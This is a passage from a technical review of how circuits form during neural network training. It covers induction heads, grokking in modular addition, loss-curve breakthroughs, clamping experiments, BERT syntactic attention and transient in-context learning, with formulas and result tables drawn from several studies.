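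In-context learning might even improve first by some other means, with induction heads forming later and taking over, which would reverse the order the hypothesis requires. The small models had a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, so a window of 2 billion tokens contains around 40. The large models had only about 15 checkpoints each, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. In most of them, the checkpoints nearest the window fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Most of the window lies between two neighbouring checkpoints, so nobody can tell whether the induction heads or the improvement came first in these models.

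Even with frequent checkpoints, a coarse measure can make changes that happen at about the same time look like a cause followed by its effect. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) compares several measures in one model. The model's accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence rose slightly after the induction pattern appeared in its heads, but the average rank of the right token improved at about the same time as the heads. Accuracy counts only whether the right token ranks first, so it doesn't change when that token rises from 50,257th place to second.

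### Gradual parts can produce a sudden change

A sudden improvement doesn't require any part of the network to change suddenly. Suppose a network can copy a token only if two components both work, and the reliability of each rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 100 units of time. To copy a passage of ten tokens, it has to get every one right. If failures are independent, the chance of success at time $t$ is

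$$\left(\frac{t}{100}\cdot\frac{t}{100}\right)^{10} = \left(\frac{t}{100}\right)^{20}$$

| Time | Each component | One token right | All ten right | Loss on the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.000001 | 13.9 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.003 | 5.8 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The success rate stays below 1% until time 79, then rises from 12% to 100% in the last ten units. No component forms at time 90. The last column, which treats the chances as the probabilities that the network gives to the correct tokens, shows no sudden change.

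Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reports of abrupt new abilities in language models came from all-or-nothing measures of this kind. Barez and colleagues accept this for some cases, but note that sharp changes also appear in continuous measures. The bump that Olsson and colleagues saw is an example, because it appears in the loss, which is continuous.

Parts that develop gradually can still cause such a bump, as in the two-weight network from the background section. Barez and colleagues describe something similar in the network of Singh and colleagues. Many of its heads developed induction behaviour gradually, their contributions were largely additive, and their combined effect produced the sharp drop. The timing of a drop is therefore a poor guide to when a component formed.

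### Modular addition, where the circuit forms before the drop

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, give the clearest example of a circuit that forms well before the loss on unseen examples falls. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but it did badly on the rest until around 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

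The finished network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that adding becomes turning. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ corresponds to the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_ka$ and $w_kb$.
2. The attention heads and hidden neurons multiply and combine these to get $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.
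3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and add up the results for all frequencies. Each cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct.

The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores only 1.4 out of 5.

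Sums of these cosines account for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead.

They then used this knowledge to define two progress measures that track the circuit at earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the loss with only the five frequencies left in, so it shows how well the circuit would do alone. The excluded loss is the loss with those five removed, so it shows how well the network does without the circuit. Both changed steadily well before the test loss fell.

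These measures divide training into three phases. The network memorises the training pairs, then forms the circuit, and finally loses the memorised solution because weight decay shrinks weights that are no longer needed. Test accuracy jumps in the last phase. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised solution had until then added noise that drowned out the circuit's answers on new pairs.

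So the drop in test loss coincides mainly with the removal of something other than the circuit. A researcher who assumed that the circuit formed when the loss fell would date it too late and look for its causes in the wrong part of training.

Nobody could have computed these two progress measures during the original run, because the five frequencies were only known at the end. The network trained on the same few thousand pairs thousands of times, with strong weight decay, and did not grok without regularisation, whereas language models train on most of their text about once. Barez and colleagues write that no study has yet shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

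### Breakthroughs that the total loss hides

Parts of a network's behaviour sometimes change quickly while the total loss declines smoothly, as in large linear networks with very many modes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such changes without deciding in advance which skills to measure.

Their method, POLCA, splits the loss in two ways. It treats each example separately, and it divides the movement of the weights into directions. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

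$$\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$$

plus a correction for curvature. The first bracket is the slope of that example's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$. The directions are those in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints, apart from any along which movement raised the loss overall. The method then groups examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

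One test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, because the network learned each position at a different time, but it did not separate out the digits that required a carry from the previous column. The highest share of carries in any group was 51% with ordinary loss curves and 97% with POLCA.

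Comparing the purest groups favours a method that produces many groups, as POLCA does by regrouping the examples for every direction. But one of the first two directions yielded a group with 90% carries, so POLCA's result probably isn't just luck. About a third of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

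In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. There are no known correct answers to check these groups against, and the researchers chose the final labels partly by hand. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and calculations of curvature that take a lot of computation, so they have tried it only on small models.

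A bump in the loss is less special than it seems, because other mechanisms may have formed in the same window through hidden breakthroughs, which don't visibly change the loss curve.

### Following circuits across checkpoints, sizes and seeds

A circuit found at one checkpoint may be absent at the next, or may use different components. Tigges and colleagues (2024) studied circuits across checkpoints and model sizes. According to the summary in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), they found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent, but the components involved fluctuated considerably. It is therefore better to follow the algorithm than a particular head, because someone who follows one head might conclude that a circuit has disappeared when another head has only taken over that head's role.

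Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked how features change during training. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for something recognisable, such as a particular preceding word. They trained a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations at many checkpoints with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present there. They used this method on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights.

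Most features that weren't present at random initialisation began to form around step 1,000. Some grew gradually and others abruptly, and most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Pythia models train on about 2 million tokens per step, so step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion tokens, close to the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. If thousands of features start to form around then, an improvement at that time could have many causes.

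Features for the preceding token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This fits the idea that induction depends on information about the preceding token. But 10,000 steps is 20 billion tokens, much later than induction heads usually form. The crosscoder's induction features respond to particular tokens in repeated patterns, so they may reflect later refinements of induction, and we can't use the dates when they appeared to determine when the heads formed.

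### Predicting when induction heads form

A theory that predicts when a circuit forms is easier to test than the claim that the circuit and a drop in the loss appeared together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives this time for a simplified two-layer transformer. The network sees $N$ item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to give its label.

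They prove that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred directions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. These weight settings form an invariant manifold. In the experiments, only three of the 19 quantities ended up large, and each is one part of an induction circuit:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
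- $\beta$ matches the final item to the label that has retrieved the same item.
- $\gamma$ copies that label to the output.

The loss dropped as these three grew. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the loss curve was nearly the same.

With only these three free to change, and some further assumptions about the inputs, they prove that $\gamma$ forms first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. Unlike the two-weight network, this one can learn from zero weights, because attention with zero weights averages the context. The average contains the right label, diluted by a factor of about $N$, so $\gamma$ grows in a time proportional to $N$. The signal for $\beta$ is diluted twice, so $\beta$ takes a time proportional to $N^2$. Once both are in place, $\alpha$ has a strong gradient and quickly completes the circuit. For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the circuit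 take about four times as long to form, which matches simulations.

In this model, attention to the preceding position develops last, whereas Ge and colleagues found that features for the preceding token develop early. This may be because the toy task has no other use for that information, while in ordinary text it helps to predict common phrases. The model also merges the key and query weights, which changed the course of learning in the linear attention networks described earlier.

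Aoyama and colleagues took the empirical route. They trained models with 50 to 350 million weights on web text, added Pythia models with up to 7 billion, and fitted a formula for the number of updates before induction heads begin to form:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences, it gives about 780 updates, or 410 million tokens. Larger batches therefore bring the heads forward in updates but delay them in tokens. Model size made no significant difference.

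The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's success, because the number of tokens is $U$ multiplied by the batch size $B$ and the context length $C$, so $B$ and $C$ affect both the predicted and observed numbers.

Longer contexts make the heads form earlier in this formula but later in the theory of Muşat and colleagues. The two results don't necessarily conflict. In ordinary text, a longer context gives the network more tokens and more repetitions per update. In the toy task, the network still predicts only one label per sequence, and a longer context adds only wrong labels.

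### What makes the inference stronger

Several kinds of further evidence can support the step from a shared window to a cause. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Finer timing. This can rule out a circuit that forms only after the improvement it is supposed to explain. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Naomi Saphra describes such a sequence in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Some of its heads link words by grammatical role, for instance a verb to its subject. This attention pattern appeared abruptly at about 20,000 steps, together with a drop in the loss, and scores on a grammar test jumped just afterwards. Even so, an unseen common cause could produce both changes with a delay between them.

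2. Many seeds. If the circuit causes the improvement, runs in which it forms early should also improve early. Comparing only the finished networks can miss this. Among 25 finished BERT models trained from different seeds, Saphra reports no significant correlation between the strength of the attention pattern and either the loss or the grammar score. The models may simply have differed too little, since suppressing or encouraging the pattern during training did affect grammar. Aoyama and colleagues used three seeds for six of their settings, and the heads began to form at nearly the same time in each, which makes the formula more credible but leaves little natural variation to exploit.

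3. Shifts under changed data or settings. Here the experimenter creates the variation. The more specific the change, the more it tells us. Batch size is a blunt instrument, because it also shifts the heads that track grammar. Repetition is closer to what induction needs. When Aoyama and colleagues kept batch size and context length fixed and reduced the share of passages in which a pair of tokens recurs, induction heads ended up weaker and developed more slowly, although they began to form at about the same time. When only 30% of passages contained such a repeat, they didn't form. To connect this with in-context learning, a study would have to show that the improvement slows down or disappears by a matching amount.

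4. A quantitative prediction made beforehand. A wrong theory is unlikely to give the right number for a run that nobody has done yet. Biderman and colleagues complain that AI researchers rarely make such predictions, and Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for early-warning signs inside networks comes from looking back over completed runs. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues is specific enough to fail. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update, for which it gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens. The observed window was 1 to 3 billion. The slowly rising learning rate may explain part of the gap, and so may the fact that the formula dates the start of the rise, but it would need to include such details before it could reliably predict a new run.

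## Experiments that intervene on circuits during training

To find out what part of a network does during learning, an experimenter has to change that part while the network trains. Ablating it after training shows only whether the finished network still depends on it.

The two tests can give different results even in a small linear network. In the earlier example where a third input was a noisy copy of the correct output, $x_1 + x_2$, the third input's unit shrank back to zero, so removing that unit from the finished network changes nothing. But while the unit was active, it left only a third of the original signal for the other two units, which slowed their growth. If we remove the third input before training, the other two units become active in about half the time.

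Naomi Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes several ways a finished network can mislead researchers. Some structures are side effects of training that the network never needed. Others are vestigial, but so entangled with the rest of the network that removing them still does damage. Ablation can also make a structure look unimportant even though the network needed it to reach its final solution, much as webbing for gliding may evolve before wings.

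### Eight heads where one is enough

Singh and colleagues trained a small transformer on handwritten characters. It had two attention layers with eight heads each, and no MLPs. Its training data contained only 50 characters, but after the sudden drop in the loss it could also handle characters it had never seen.

Ablating most of the second-layer heads in the trained network has little effect, because the strongest head can do nearly the whole task alone. To see what the others did during learning, the researchers trained the network with all but one second-layer head switched off from the start, and repeated this for each head. Every head learned the task almost perfectly alone, but later than the full network did, so the extra heads speed up learning.

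The full network learned faster than its fastest head does alone, so the heads probably help one another rather than learn independently, plausibly because they share the previous-token heads in the first layer. The researchers found three of these, each of which fed into at least one of the strongest induction heads. The heads also formed in a different order when they trained together. The second head to form in the full network was the third slowest on its own.

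Later heads might specialise in correcting the errors that earlier heads leave, as dormant units do in the algorithm of Kunin and colleagues, but the evidence is mixed. On its own, the strongest head gets 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong, and the other heads tend to do worse on those sequences than on the rest. However, the strongest head is relatively bad at copying two of the five labels, and two later heads copy those labels almost perfectly.

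### Clamping

Clamping holds chosen activations at set values while the rest of the network trains as usual. It is more selective than switching off a head, which removes everything the head does. Singh and colleagues took the idea from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of brain cells precisely.

They explain the reasoning with a toy model of three vectors that are multiplied together, but three single weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose the network computes $abcx$, the correct output is $x$, and every weight starts at 0.01. Under gradient flow, the product takes about 99 units of time to reach half its target. If we clamp $c$ at 1, it takes 4.6 units, and the loss still has a plateau. If we clamp both $b$ and $c$ at 1, it takes 0.7 units, and the loss falls exponentially from the start because the growth of $a$ no longer depends on other weights growing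 first.

Researchers can use clamps to look for hidden parts of a circuit. If the loss still plateaus after a clamp, the remaining computation probably contains several parts that depend on one another, but if the loss falls smoothly, it probably doesn't.

Measurements on checkpoints can't separate these cases. Suppose we save copies of the weights during an ordinary run, then set $b$ and $c$ to 1 in each copy and compute the loss. The loss curve still has a plateau and a drop, because $a$ stayed small in that run until the other weights had grown. Singh and colleagues found the same problem in their transformer. The checkpoint measure for copying changed abruptly, but the loss fell smoothly when copying was the only thing left to learn.

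The researchers clamped activations because fixing trained weights, though a simpler way to clamp a computation, proved unreliable. When they took the first layer from a trained network and trained a new second layer on top, the second layer learned much faster if it started from the same random seed as the first. Different networks store the same information along different directions in the residual stream, so a new second layer has to learn which directions to read.

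### The three subcircuits

The main experiment kept only the strongest induction head active in the second layer and supplied perfect versions of different parts of the computation.

| Supplied by the clamp | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the preceding token in one first-layer head | Everything else | Plateau and drop, much as before |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop that takes about 40% as long |
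| Attention to the correct label | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact. The first attends to the preceding token and carries its identity forward, the second matches the final character with the right position, and the third copies the label at that position to the output. Most earlier work focused on matching and assumed that copying was easy.

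Each subcircuit is of little use while the others are weak. Attending to the correct label hardly lowers the loss if the head can't copy it, and good copying doesn't help much if attention is spread over both labels, so the gradients on all three subcircuits are small at first. As one subcircuit improves, the gradients on the others grow, and the loss falls suddenly even though each subcircuit develops smoothly. Muşat and colleagues later derived three quantities that play the same roles in their theory of when induction heads form.

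The subcircuits also explain why the drop comes later with some data. Using more characters delayed only matching, while more possible labels delayed only copying. Either change delayed the full circuit, so the timing of the drop alone wouldn't have shown which subcircuit was responsible. Supplying only the previous-token step didn't separate the two effects either, because matching and copying still had to develop together.

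Experiments on other tasks also suggest that attention is the slow part to learn. Gopalani and Hu trained a transformer to add neighbouring numbers. Multiplying the attention on the relevant numbers by 10 from the start made the network learn sooner, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. When they fixed the embeddings and attention weights at their final values and trained the other parts from scratch, the plateau disappeared. The plateau remained when they instead fixed the trained hidden neurons.

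Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a transformer to report whether particular sets of three bits, chosen from 16, contained an odd number of ones. The loss fell in abrupt steps as the network learned which bits mattered for each output. When the researchers biased attention towards the right bits, the network learned smoothly and almost at once. In Pythia language models, they copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after an ability appeared into the checkpoint just before. This recovered most of the ability, which shows that the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns. Because this second experiment intervened on checkpoints rather than on training, it doesn't explain why those patterns formed when they did.

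### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested whether BERT's grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern that links words by grammatical role. They added a regulariser, an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j)$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss for the missing words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. The grammar test consists of pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, so guessing would score 0.50. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

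| Syntactic attention | Loss on missing words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the experimenters suppressed the attention pattern, the model never made its usual jump in grammatical ability, and when they promoted it, the jump came early. This is much better evidence that the pattern affects grammatical ability than the order of events in an ordinary run, because the experimenters changed the pattern themselves.

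General damage to the model could explain the lower grammar score, since the regulariser also made the model worse at filling in words. This is less likely because the model with promoted attention had an even higher loss and kept its full grammar score. A more serious problem is that grammatically related words are often close together. Chen and colleagues suggest that suppression encourages the model to treat a text as an unordered collection of words. The lower score could therefore come partly from reduced attention to nearby words in general.

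They conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. This overstates the effect on the average score, since the suppressed model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. They acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it loses.

When syntactic attention was suppressed, the loss dropped early, at about 6,000 steps, well before syntactic attention normally forms, and for a short time this model did better than the other two. Chen and colleagues infer that the model had developed a competing strategy that syntactic attention normally holds back. This would explain why a brief suppression slightly improved the model, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

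The finished model depended on the timing of the suppression as well as its strength. Releasing the suppression early let syntactic attention form sooner and more strongly than usual. Releasing it after the alternative strategy had developed was too late to produce the usual spike. Models did worst when the suppression was released during the early drop.

### Neurons that matter in the first epoch

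Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied neurons that respond mainly to one kind of image. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier with skip connections, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They measured selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average response to its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average response to all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for its favourite class and 1 for the rest scores 0.5.

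In the finished network, removing the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers did less harm than removing random neurons. Selectivity in these layers rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few. Removing selective neurons did more harm at those early checkpoints than later, but at every stage it did less harm than removing random neurons.

The researchers then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers. Networks given a strong penalty from the start of training ended with clearly lower accuracy than ordinary networks, while those penalised from the end of the first epoch did about as well. Both groups kept the penalty for the rest of training, so the lower accuracy must have come from penalising selectivity during the first epoch.

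Ranadive and colleagues therefore think the selective neurons in a finished network are left over from a period when they were essential. Biderman and colleagues use this case to argue that studying only finished networks can mislead. The neurons seem to be mostly a by-product of how training began, although researchers had hoped they would make networks easier to interpret.

The evidence that selective neurons are remnants is stronger than the evidence that they were essential. When the researchers lifted the penalty on selectivity after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs, so the lasting damage required both an early start and continued pressure. A strong penalty may also disrupt a newly initialised network for reasons unrelated to selectivity. In the first few epochs, both penalising and rewarding selectivity made the network predict some classes too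 often. A weak penalty from the start made little difference, and rewarding selectivity didn't improve learning. The researchers leave open how selective neurons would help.

### Training without a reward for copying

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, based on when the heads form and on ablations. A more direct test is to prevent the heads from forming, for example by changing which tokens count towards the loss.

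Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimated how giving more weight to each token in the data would affect each attention head. They put these estimates in a matrix and split it into modes, one of which links repeated passages in the text to the induction circuit. They then retrained a two-layer language model with 3 million weights, using four seeds for each setting. Ignoring the tokens most closely linked to the circuit almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving those tokens two or four times the weight made the heads form sooner and become stronger. This shows that the circuit depends on a particular kind of training signal, but they didn't test in-context learning on other tasks.

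*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this in models with a billion weights. Its method, Hapax, leaves a token out of the loss if it and the token before it have already appeared together in the text. For example, after "Harry Potter" has appeared once, any later "Potter" that follows "Harry" doesn't count towards the loss, although it stays in the model's input. This removed about 32% of the training signal.

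On repeated sequences of random tokens, the Hapax model's final accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, in relative terms. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head developed gradually. Counting fewer tokens in the loss doesn't by itself explain the difference. After 5,000 steps, the Hapax model copied with 13.3% accuracy, while a control model that ignored the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%.

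The researchers then used 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of copying one. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should continue with "Cairo". Both models acquired this ability at about the same time. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. In some of these tasks, the right answer appeared among the examples, so copying could help. When the researchers excluded these cases, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model rose to 22.1%.

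These results narrow the claim about induction heads more than they contradict it. Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This measure jumped in the ordinary model and got worse in the Hapax model, so the jump seems to depend on copying. But when Şahin and colleagues used only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model improved without a jump, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from the Hapax model's. The sudden formation of induction heads therefore explains the improvement in copying, but it doesn't seem necessary for learning from examples more generally.

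Hapax reduces copying without eliminating it, so weak induction heads may still contribute. Previous-token heads have other uses, and later heads can use their output. Inserting the output of a trained layer with such heads into an untrained network raised the highest prefix-matching score from 0.076 to 0.122. A stricter version of Hapax, which also ignored near-repeats, cut accuracy on random repeats by 89%. Among tasks with a significant difference, it did worse than the ordinary model on 17 of 24 with the standard examples, but better on 16 of 26 when the examples excluded the answer. This version ignored over half of the tokens, so it probably lost other useful training signals too.

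The main comparison used one seed. Two more seeds, trained under slightly different technical conditions, and a model with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends. Absolute accuracy was low, especially in translation, where neither model averaged more than about 6%. The experiment shows that some simple forms of in-context learning can develop without the usual transition, but more complex forms could behave differently.

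### Runs that would never happen naturally

Singh and colleagues also forced an induction head to attend only to the wrong label. The loss still fell smoothly, and the network learned the task by copying both labels from the context and subtracting the wrong one. This solution doesn't normally form when there are five labels, perhaps because it works poorly when attention is imperfect. If a network learns smoothly with part of it clamped, the remaining computation is easy to learn under those conditions, but ordinary training may not use it.

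Even clamps that supply correct activations make the task artificially easy. An ordinary network adds a token's own identity and the record of the preceding token together in the residual stream, and the next layer has to disentangle them. The clamp on the previous-token step supplies them separately. Clamps can also remove something useful. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the preceding token hardly affected learning, but forcing all eight to do so slowed it severely. The researchers suspect this is because the other heads normally help with copying.

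Changing the training data avoids activations that the network could never produce itself, but the effect can still differ from what the experimenter intended. Wang and Murfet also worked with transformers that judge whether brackets are correctly nested. Checking the nesting and just counting the brackets fitted the original training data equally well. The researchers added sequences meant to make counting harder to learn, and more networks did learn nesting, but their measurements suggested that the sequences had mainly made nesting easier to learn. A successful intervention is therefore only weak evidence for the theory behind it.

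Clamping is also limited by scale. Singh and colleagues could train their network in about seven minutes on a laptop. They estimate that a clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as a measurement on a checkpoint, which would be practical in larger models if the clamped parts learned quickly. Knowing what the correct activations look like is harder. Researchers can easily specify them for an induction head, but nobody can for most of what a language model does. Hapax worked on larger models because it's possible to find repeated pairs of tokens without knowing how the network works internally.

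### How far the saddle theory applies

The toy model provably has a saddle where all three vectors are zero. The gradient vanishes there, and a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in a good direction lowers the loss only in proportion to $\varepsilon^3$. With two vectors, the reduction is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so training escapes sooner. Depth has the same effect in linear networks.

The transformer behaves similarly. Supplying the copying step shortens the plateau, and supplying the previous-token step as well nearly removes it. Extra heads speed up learning, as in the linear attention experiments of Zhang and colleagues. But something other than a saddle could be the cause. The simplified induction network of Muşat and colleagues also learns slowly from zero weights, even though zero isn't a saddle there.

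Singh and colleagues also trained with Adam, under which small weights don't grow in proportion to their size as they do under gradient flow. Their network had already learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence by the time of the plateau, so if there is a saddle nearby, it comes later than the saddle at zero in the toy model. Training with plain gradient descent from different initial weight scales would help test whether the plateau is a wait near a saddle, since smaller initial weights should lengthen such a wait by a predictable amount.

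The BERT and ResNet results resemble the theory more loosely. In BERT, one structure helps another form, and two strategies seem to compete to reduce the same error. But Chen and colleagues locate each breakthrough at the sharpest bend in a curve, which doesn't show that the gradient was close to zero. In ResNet-50, early and late layers represent images similarly at first, which Ranadive and colleagues take as a sign that the network is nearly linear. They speculate that selective neurons provide a crude shortcut during this period. The saddle theory attributes near-linearity to tiny weights, but in ResNet-50 the skip connections alone could make the layers look alike.

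## Circuits that form and then disappear

A transformer can learn to use its context and then stop doing so if training continues long enough. The experiments in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of data but trained for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling.

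### Data that either strategy can solve

Each training sequence contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters and a ninth image without a label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Another three showed a second character, so the network couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the answer from the context or memorize it. The decline in copying is surprising because copying was enough to solve the task.

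The researchers distinguished the strategies using the two tests from the background section, except that the in-context test used familiar characters, relabelled 0 and 1 at random. A 12-layer network trained on 1,600 characters first got better at the in-context test and then worse, while its score on the in-weights test rose slowly. It labelled the training sequences perfectly, so the training results alone would not have revealed the change. The same rise and fall occurred when the researchers replaced the images with token embeddings from Llama language models.

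They then varied the network and the data:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider residual stream | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More images per character (10 to 20) | Higher peak, faster decline |
| Moderately uneven character frequencies | Much later peak, slow decline |
| Very uneven character frequencies | Never forms |
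| Moderate L2 regularisation | No decline during the run |

More characters probably help because each one comes up less often, so the network memorises it more slowly. For the same total of 256,000 images, 12,800 characters with 20 images each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 images each. In the moderately uneven data, the tenth most common character came up a tenth as often as the most common one. When it came up only a hundredth as often, a few characters dominated the data and the network memorised them.

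The effect of width suggests that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream. A wider network might instead be better at in-context learning, so the researchers trained networks on data that only one of the strategies could solve. Extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning, so its benefit on the mixed data probably came from reduced competition.

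L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, stopped the decline in in-context learning and made in-weights learning fade instead, so in-context learning seems to need smaller weights. Penalising only the attention layers didn't prevent the decline, but penalising the layers of hidden neurons or the image encoder reduced it. Earlier work had found that hidden neurons store much of what a transformer memorises, which also suggests that memorisation displaces in-context learning. In grokking, the change goes the other way, from a memorised solution to a general one.

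### A hybrid final strategy

To find the mechanism, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no other hidden neurons. They rotated and flipped the characters to get 12,800 classes with 20 images each. The context held only two labelled images, one of which always belonged to the same class as the image in question. Four tests tracked the network's strategy:

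| Test | What the context contains | What succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | Both classes, relabelled 0 and 1 | Copying the label next to the matching image |
| In-weights | Neither the right class nor the right label | Recalling the label from the weights alone |
| Hybrid | The right label, next to an image of the wrong class | Recalling which of the labels in the context belongs to the image |
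| Flip | Both classes, with their usual labels swapped | Copying scores 1, recall scores 0 |

Suppose that character X always has the label 24 in training and character Y always has 25. The flip test swaps the labels, showing X with 25 and Y with 24, and then has the network label X. The network outputs 25 if it copies the label from the matching image, or 24 if it relies on its training.

The flip score rose to a peak and then fell to zero. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present and the balance shifted from one to the other. But the network hardly learned to recall labels unaided. Even after much longer training, its accuracy on the in-weights test was 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all the labels. On the hybrid test, it chose the right one of the two labels in the context 98.7% of the time. Singh and colleagues call this strategy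 context-constrained in-weights learning.

Heads in the second layer attend to the label that training has associated with the image, wherever that label appears in the context, and copy it to the output. When the researchers forced one head at a time to attend more to one of the two labels, the output followed the change in attention almost perfectly.

The heads divide this work in a complicated way. On average they all behave alike, but on a particular sequence two heads can attend differently. Sharpening any single head's attention improves that head on its own but often makes the whole network worse. The researchers suspect that the eight heads have to store 12,800 associations in overlapping form, though they call their evidence preliminary. In the induction circuit that Singh and colleagues studied in 2024, by contrast, the heads' contributions largely added up.

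### The same heads with different inputs

The second-layer heads that carry out the hybrid strategy are the induction heads from the earlier stage, but they now receive different information from the first layer. During the in-context stage, first-layer heads act as previous-token heads, attending from each label to the image before it. Later, they attend from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues think these first-layer heads then turn the label into a typical code for its class, which would let the second layer keep matching and copying as before, but they couldn't check this directly.

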